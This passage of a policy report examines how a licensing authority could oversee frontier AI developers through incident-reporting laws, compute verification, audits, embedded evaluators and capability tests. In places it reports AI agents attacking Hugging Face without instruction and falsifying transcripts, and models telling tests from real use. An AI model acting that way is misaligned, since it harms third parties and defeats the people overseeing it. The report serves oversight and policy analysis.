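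Illinois and New York allow 72 hours to report an incident where California allows 15 days, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. All three states define a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
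- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

So a company whose frontier model is stolen apparently doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt. According to the California committee's analysis, this limit to actual harm was a late change to the bill. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met any of the first three definitions, because it seems to have injured nobody and done far less than $1 billion of damage. It might have met the fourth, since agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, but OpenAI could have replied that this did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. The EU's code looks stricter here. It gives signatories five days to report a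 serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, counted from when they learn that the model was involved.

California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report incidents but could not be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

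State officials may see less than an auditor does. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor the unredacted versions but entitles the state's agency and attorney general only to the redacted audit report. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because it requires companies to make truthful disclosures without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. A licensing authority would have to make that decision, and could hardly do so from a document the applicant had redacted.

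### The federal rules of 2023 and 2024

For about a year, the federal government had a reporting scheme that covered earlier stages of training. President Biden's October 2023 order told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, these companies had to report on training and the security around it, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies also had to report the location and power of large computing clusters.

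The main legal basis appears to have been section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024, according to its social media posts, but it published few details. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have reported every quarter if they had a large cluster or planned to train a model above the threshold within six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions, normally with 30 days to answer.

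Commerce had not finalized this rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the proposal, Commerce would have learned of Aldermere's first model before pretraining began if the company counted all its planned training together. No current state law gives officials notice that early.

The legal basis was also weaker than a new statute would be. Republican politicians and some industry groups argued that the Defense Production Act was about producing things, not restricting them. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis called the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but acknowledged that Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, so requiring ongoing reports in peacetime was unusual. The memorandum also concluded that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI. Later bills in Congress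 would create new reporting duties, but none had become law by late November 2026.

### What developers still need not report

Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in 2024, in which developers would tell the government about their training runs and the uses of their models. Developers would also report risks, incidents and safeguards to the government, to one another and to independent experts. Only developers that contributed information would receive any, so that none could benefit from its rivals' reports while keeping its own failures secret. Kolt and colleagues also suggested a kind of bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith.

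The scheme's lists are specific enough to compare with the law.

| Item in the scheme | Closest present duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Upcoming runs, with data, compute and reward functions | EU notice that a model will meet the threshold | The plan itself; any notice to a state |
| Near misses | Incident reports, including some deception by models | Most events that did no serious harm |
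| Safety tests, with the underlying code and data | Summaries at release; the EU can ask for more | Automatic delivery before release |
| All biological data used in training | General description of the data in EU documentation | The list |
| Training hardware, data-centre locations and known software flaws | Published description of security practices | Nearly all the details |
| Safeguards that failed, or that the company never adopted | Illinois audits from 2028, for departures from the company's framework | Prompt reports of ordinary failures |
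| Warnings to other developers | Anonymised annual reports by the states | Anything fast enough to act on |

For a licensing authority, the most serious omissions are near misses and the plan for the run. A near miss is often the only evidence that a safeguard is weak before it fails completely. If an authority had the plan for reinforcement learning, it could ask how the company checks for faulty graders like the one OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack.

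The annual reports would do little to warn other companies. If a developer reported an incident in February 2027, California might not mention it until January 2028, and its report would not name the company. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. By contrast, OpenAI's public disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records within days.

The scheme doesn't settle whether developers should report at fixed times or when a model reaches some level of capability, and a licensing law would have to. Under the scheme, a government recipient also needs good security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Three of the offices in the laws above belong to emergency-management and financial agencies, which would have to hire most of that expertise. New York plans to charge large developers for its office's costs, so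 finding staff there may be harder than paying them.

### How far American law lets the government go

The government can collect information that contains trade secrets, but the law limits how it can use or disclose that information. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerns pesticides, whose makers must submit safety data before they can sell a product. Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to use its data in judging rivals' applications and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the statute allowed the agency to use and disclose the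 data. Monsanto had no claim for what it submitted after that, because it knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell.

A licensing law should therefore state at the outset who will see an application and what the authority may publish. A developer might still object that the bargain isn't voluntary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court declined to treat selling ordinary produce, in this case raisins, as a special benefit that the government can exchange for property. Aldermere could argue that training a model, which today requires no one's permission, is more like selling raisins than selling pesticides. The argument seems weaker for a model that might help someone make a weapon, and it matters mainly if the authority wants to publish the data or share it with rivals.

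The First Amendment may limit what a regulator can make a developer write. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Although the state had planned to keep the reports confidential, the court thought the rule was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on contested questions about speech. A developer might make the same argument against a requirement to assess its own catastrophic risks. The comparison is imperfect, since a cyberattack is not speech. Even so, a regulator would face less legal risk if it asked for dates, compute, logs and test results and drew its own conclusions.

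Demands for records also count as searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested before a neutral decision-maker had reviewed the demand. An AI law could meet this objection by giving developers a few days to challenge a request before any penalty applies. Inspectors generally need a warrant or consent to enter business premises, including data centres, except in a few closely regulated industries such as mining and firearms dealing. The licensing law could provide for quick warrants, and for immediate access in emergencies.

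### Keeping the information safe

Kolt and colleagues worry that criminals or hostile states could intercept the reports, and some items in their own scheme would be very attractive to a thief. One is a developer's list of known flaws in the software it uses for training, with the developer's reasons for not fixing them. A file of these lists from every developer would help an attacker choose which developer to target.

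Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of their file leaking in a year, and an authority then stores copies of all five files in an office that is just as secure. Each file's chance of leaking rises to about 4 per cent, because it can now be stolen from two places. The chance of all five leaking together rises from almost zero to at least 2 per cent. The added risk would be small only if the authority were much more secure than the developers, which it might not be at first.

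Kolt and colleagues suggest giving each recipient only what it needs. A biosecurity agency could receive the biological test results, and a cybersecurity agency could receive information about software flaws. Other developers would learn how an incident happened but not how the company had built the model. The state laws contain some weaker protections. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests, and Illinois also exempts auditors' working papers. But officials in all three can pass incident reports to other parts of government. California and Illinois require them to "strongly consider" the security risks first, while New York leaves the decision to the office's discretion.

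The most sensitive material can stay with the developer. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes and copies, and a licensing authority could accept similar terms for weights, training data and security details. An inspector who can't keep a copy will struggle to prove later that a document has changed. To address this, the developer could give the authority a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them.

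Confidentiality does little to reduce developers' fear of liability. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which protect a company from legal liability for taking part in the reporting scheme. American aviation has a limited version. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. A licensing law could similarly prevent a prompt report of a near miss from being used as evidence against the developer that sent it. This protection should cover only the report, not the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a developer could protect itself from almost any claim by reporting first.

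## Checking what developers report

A penalty for false statements only works if the authority can detect them. When a developer reports that a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the authority can accept the figure or check that it is consistent with others, such as the number of chips and the length of the run. Consistent figures may still all be false, so the authority can also verify the figure with evidence the developer doesn't control, such as readings from the electricity company's meter.

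Developers control some kinds of evidence more than others. If an inspector tests a model on the developer's computers, for example, the answers are genuine, but the developer chose which model to load. The table gives the best check an authority could arrange with today's technology if the law gave it access.

| What the authority needs to know | Best check today | Evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
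| Size and location of a known cluster | Verification | Inspectors can visit, and the chip seller and power company have records |
| Total compute available on that cluster | Verification of an upper limit | The limit depends on assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran |
| Compute used for one model | Consistency | No outside record links operations to a particular model |
| Security | Partial verification | Testers can try to break in, but may miss a weakness |
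| What the model can do | Partial verification | Assessors can run their own tests on the model they receive |
| Training data, tasks and graders | Consistency | Assessors can sample the files but can't show that none are missing |
| Agents' behaviour inside the company | Consistency | The logs come from the developer's own systems |
| Whether there are other models or clusters | Mostly the developer's word | Chip sales or an employee may reveal them |

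### What a cluster could have trained

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 chips over 90 days. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a plausible average for a large run. The cluster could have done

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

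or about three times the declared figure.

The explanation may be innocent. The declared run would take up 2.9 million of the cluster's 9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). The developer might say that it used 3.2 million of the rest to serve users and 1.6 million for experiments. It might also have lost 0.7 million to failed training runs and 0.6 million to repairs and idle time.

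The authority can test some of these claims. If a chip processes 125 tokens a second when it serves users, 3.2 million chip-days should produce about 35 trillion tokens. If customers' invoices account for only half that number, 1.6 million chip-days are unexplained. Used for training, those chip-days could supply another 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

But the authority would have to estimate the serving speed, and a 20 per cent error would correspond to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, more than twice the EU's threshold. The check could therefore expose a hidden run as large as the declared one but could easily miss a much smaller one. The upper limit is uncertain too. At 50 per cent of full speed, the cluster could have done 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and many chips work about twice as fast when using less precise numbers.

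Even an exact total would not identify the model. The same 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have trained one very large model or three smaller ones, or improved a model that somebody else had trained. The calculation also leaves out any cluster the authority doesn't know about.

### Records that other companies hold

A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and how those chips are connected. The connections are a useful clue to what a customer is doing, because a large training run needs fast links between all its chips, while a chatbot can run on many small, separate groups. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers keep records for governments and verify some of what their customers do. However, providers don't normally look at customers' code or data, and some have a financial interest in the customer. For example, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI,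 and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

Records of chip sales can reveal computers that a developer left out of its report. If a manufacturer delivered 160,000 chips to a company that declares a cluster of 100,000, the authority can ask where the other 60,000 are. Buyers can resell chips, so the authority would also need reports of later transfers.

Location checks could help to trace chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method can't show what the chip is computing, and it fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Nvidia had developed optional location software by December 2025, but an authority could not rely on it unless owners were required to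 use it.

Regulators can use electricity records to test a developer's claim that its chips stood idle. If each busy chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and use about 300 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. A bill for that much electricity would contradict a claim that half the chips were off. The pattern of use may also help distinguish training from serving users, because chips in a training run tend to work and pause together, whereas demand from users rises and falls over the day. But a developer with its own generators might control the records, and doing both kinds of work at one site would make the pattern harder to read.

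### Proving how a model was trained

Chip and power records can't connect a computation to a particular set of weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suggested a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the data it used between them. A verifier then picks a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

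Repeating 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 700,000 chip-hours at the speeds above, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. That is affordable, but a sample this small can miss falsified records if they cover only a little of the run. Suppose the developer saved 1,001 checkpoints, which divide the run into 1,000 stretches, and falsified the data records for five of those stretches. A verifier that repeats ten stretches chosen at random has only about a 5 per cent chance of picking any of the five.

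The comparison is also inexact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The verifier has to accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to fake a proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) responds to earlier attacks. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint came from training on the data the developer listed. This method caught the attacks known at the time, but Choi and colleagues tested it on models far smaller than frontier ones.

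A complete proof for one model would not show that the developer trained no others. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save traces of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared run each trace came from. If an undeclared run used a tenth of the chips, and each of those had saved a usable trace, inspecting 30 chips would give about a 96 per cent chance of detecting the run. The proposal depends on tamper-resistant chip software and a reliable register of chips.

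| Source | Readiness | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Usable now, given a legal duty to report | Low, because providers already keep them for billing | Developers that own their chips or split a run among providers |
| Chip sales and location | Sales records exist; location checks are at an early stage | Low for sales; higher if owners have to replace chips | Resale, smuggling and older chips |
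| Power use | Usable now for large sites | Low | Shows activity, not its purpose |
| Proof of training | Research | Moderate computing cost, plus access to secret data and code | Faked proofs and undeclared models |

An authority could begin with the first three sources, but to verify independently what went into a model, it would have to send people to inspect the developer's own records.

### How far an audit can see

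Auditors who can only query a model send it prompts and read its replies. They can show that it will help with a dangerous task, but if they fail to get help, someone else might still succeed. If they have the weights, they can also train a copy to stop refusing, or examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it detects that it is being tested.

Training records show what the developer rewarded and how the model changed during training, including the growing habit of probing nearby systems that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Interviews can uncover information that nobody wrote down or passed on, such as what some OpenAI staff knew in June about the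 agents' message board.

Reviewers who get more access must still trust the company. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received an unredacted internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the report's argument depended on. The answers were still statements by the company under review, and METR could not publish them at the time.

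Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Can auditors reach it now? | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes; it is the peak of current practice | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | It is the near-term goal for the leading developers | Whether claims about the company's wider risks hold up, with less reliance on its statements |
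| AAL-3 | No | More about the whole company, on fewer assumptions, but without ruling out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | No | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters |

A licensing authority would have to wait a long time for AAL-4. If it accepted AAL-2 instead, it would have to tolerate some risk that a determined developer had deceived everyone, and rely on whistleblowers and penalties to reduce that risk. Accepting AAL-2 seems reasonable for most decisions, but less so for decisions about a model whose theft or escape could kill many people.

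Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of Aldermere's sandbox, for instance, would have lapsed when the company rebuilt the server from which its agents download software. They also call for a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have both experience of the market for audits and a stake in it.

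### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended a weaker version of the idea to more companies.

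The accord's signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though the president called it "morally binding". The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a sympathetic auditor and a narrow test and still claim to have complied. According to the text, though, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations"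 (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

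OpenAI's four agreements, signed in November, are narrower. The research group Transluce will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's, but the group will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

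According to an announcement quoted by thezvi, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Even so, an assessment of the training run covers much of what a regulator would need to know before letting a developer continue.

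Access to staff is harder to arrange. OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo Research can have substantive conversations with, though Apollo can ask to add others. Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. A critic complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

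Employees may also fear the consequences of talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke rules on sensitive company information. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful in interviews. A licensing law could protect conversations with approved evaluators in the same way as reports to the authority.

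### Who pays, and who gets the report

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. It raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

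Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 researchers and others had signed an open letter in September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out conditions for credible evaluations. These include that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the first of these.

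Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. Its terms with METR are much freer, but it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

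The terms don't provide for reports to a licensing authority. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and none of its published terms provides for a report to government. It can't publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of these. A licence could require auditors to give the authority an unredacted report, with secure handling, and leave the public version to separate negotiations.

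Evaluators also have no power to intervene and can only observe and warn, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. Their findings would have more effect if the authority could suspend a licence based on them.

### What outsiders have done so far

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before any METR staff were embedded at the company. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, based partly on an unredacted version (METR, 2026). METR also reviewed a later draft and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to resemble it. Such a review can improve a developer's argument, but it starts from the questions the developer chose to answer.

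The Hugging Face investigation began with the incident itself. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

Even a larger team of embedded evaluators would have to use automated searches, because there are too many transcripts to read. Six people who each read for six hours a day, at ten minutes per transcript, would need about 650 working days to get through the 141,000 that Anthropic searched after the attack. An authority should therefore ask how many known problems the searches miss. The developer or a second evaluator could test this by planting examples in the logs.

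By late November, METR had started work inside Anthropic. OpenAI had signed its agreements, but Transluce's team had not yet arrived. It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators find problems that developers would have missed or kept quiet.

### The risk of capture

Evaluators depend on developers for access, and some may hope to work for them later. Over time, evaluators may come to see a developer's problems as the developer does, and an authority that relies on them would adopt the same view. When this happens to a regulator, economists call it capture. Aviation and banking have long dealt with two versions of the problem.

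The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The agency had left the software out of a report that shaped pilots' manuals and training because it relied on what Boeing had told it. A House committee investigation also highlighted a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did certification work for the agency reported undue pressure.

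After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the agency to approve the individual employees and introduced penalties for interfering with them. By contrast, OpenAI, the company being checked, has the power to approve Transluce's staff. Screening for security risks is reasonable, but an authority could do it and give the company a chance to object.

Bank supervision is a closer comparison to embedded evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has made this comparison too. American regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, which chooses them and receives their findings, while Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

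Permanent examiners also miss things. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners from one federal regulator in 2012, when a trading unit in London lost roughly $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the unit out of its reports, and that the regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs. Six people at an AI developer could easily miss something comparable.

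*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence on what makes examiners strict. It covers American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn, on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. Concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources better explained the difference. An AI authority might face similar pressures if its government saw a developer as a national champion.

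*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. Factories there normally hired their own. In the experiment, some factories instead got an auditor picked at random, whose fee came from a central pool and whose readings other engineers sometimes repeated. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

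A licensing authority could copy most of this design. It could charge every developer a fee, assign the evaluators itself and have its own staff repeat some of the tests. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than Aldermere loses if its 60,000 chips stand idle for two days. Finding enough evaluators would be harder than paying them, because few organisations are qualified. Reuters also reported that developers had discussed barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. An authority that accepted this restriction might have hardly anyone left to assign.

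## What evaluations can show an authority

An authority that tests a model itself relies less on the developer's account of it. But evaluators run several kinds of test, and the kind a developer offers may not be relevant to the authority's decision.

### Four kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators make it try. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it obeys a rule that interferes with its task. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get around protections like refusals and monitoring software. Human uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who don't.

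| Kind | Usual set-up | Licensing question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Safeguards off; evaluators supply tools and computing time | How secure must the weights be, and may training continue? |
| Propensity evaluation | A realistic task with an opportunity to misbehave | May the model work as an agent, and with what access? |
| Safeguard test | The product as customers would get it, with experts attacking it | May the developer release the model, and to whom? |
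| Human uplift study | Some people work with the model and others without it, at random | Would the model's abilities make real harm more likely? |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, switches off developers' safeguards when it tests capabilities, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. It notes that the public doesn't get models in this form. A high score is therefore a good reason to guard the model's weights, since a thief could also remove the safeguards, but a weaker reason to refuse a release that keeps the safeguards on.

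Safeguard tests and propensity evaluations are also easy to confuse. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, it worked separately on protecting against people who abuse the model's hacking skills and against unauthorised actions by the model. A model that refuses to help any criminal may still exceed its instructions while working for an honest user. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

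### Why failure proves less than success

If a model breaks into a test network, that shows it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, lacked a tool, failed at an unrelated step or been unlucky. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

A model that fails an evaluation may still have the capability being tested. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One of them, "Cooling Tower", represents an organisation with industrial control systems. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned that this did not necessarily make the model bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May a newer checkpoint solved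 Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The newer checkpoint may have been more capable, but an authority that had recorded "cannot attack industrial systems" in April would have had to correct the record a month later.

The result also depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. In April, AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. In a later summary, AISI says that raising such caps changes both the measured capability and how fast the whole field appears to advance.

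A report that a model failed a test is of little use to an authority unless it states how much computing time the evaluators allowed. A developer applying for a licence could submit a graph of the model's success rate against computing time. If the curve has flattened, more effort of the same kind probably wouldn't improve the model's results. If it is still rising at the time limit, the evaluators stopped too early to conclude much. The authority should base that limit on how much computing time an attacker could afford.

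Evaluators can also choose a test that differs too much from the danger they are assessing. On AISI's short expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, at 71.4 per cent against 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But in May, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, which tests a complete attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer Mythos checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models confidently, but an authority worried about complete attacks should still look mainly at tests of this kind.

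### The network that was supposed to hold

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a harder cyber range that it had spent five months building, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

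GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At least half of these runs would have failed under a cap of 50 million tokens. A cost of $168 per run would hardly limit a criminal who had the model without its safeguards.

Twelve successes in twelve runs would normally imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about 78 per cent. But a set-up mistake in all the runs let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only by breaking in. The results are strong evidence that the models can take over this network from the inside, even without login details. It is still unknown how often they could get in from outside, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

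The test conditions also limit what the result shows. The network had automated protection but no human security team, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows' defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes the model exploiting a flaw in a common browser that was running without one of its usual protections. The flaw alone would not give an attacker full control of a browser with those protections in place.

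For a licence decision, Zero Energy would justify very strong security for both models' weights and close control over who may use them without safeguards. It does not show that an ordinary customer of either model could do the same. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so an authority that licensed the release then would have learned about this ability about three months later and might have had to reopen its decision.

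### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers seek licences for 1,000 models, and 10 per cent exceed a danger threshold. A test catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

| | Exceeds the threshold | Does not exceed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model passes | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4 per cent. In symbols, if p is the share of candidates above the threshold, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

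P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The pass is useful evidence, because it lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm, and it probably isn't for a model that could help to kill thousands of people. Only 80 of the 170 flagged models (47 per cent) are dangerous, so a sensible authority would respond to a flag with more tests before refusing a licence.

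The share of candidate models that are dangerous matters as much as the quality of the test. If half of them exceed the threshold, which is plausible once earlier models have come close to it, a model that passes the same test still has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous. To judge the risk from a test result, an authority needs some prior estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, and the developer's forecasts from before training are one source for that estimate.

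Detection may also be worse than evaluators believe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If this evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate from 80 to 40 per cent, 60 of 100 dangerous models would pass, along with 810 safe ones. A model that passed would then have a 6.9 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is less than a third below the risk before testing.

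All of these rates are invented, and nobody has good figures for real tests. Evaluators can estimate a detection rate by testing models they know are hiding an ability. AISI has compared ten detection methods in such an exercise. The estimate would still apply only to models like those tested.

### Why more tests may not help much

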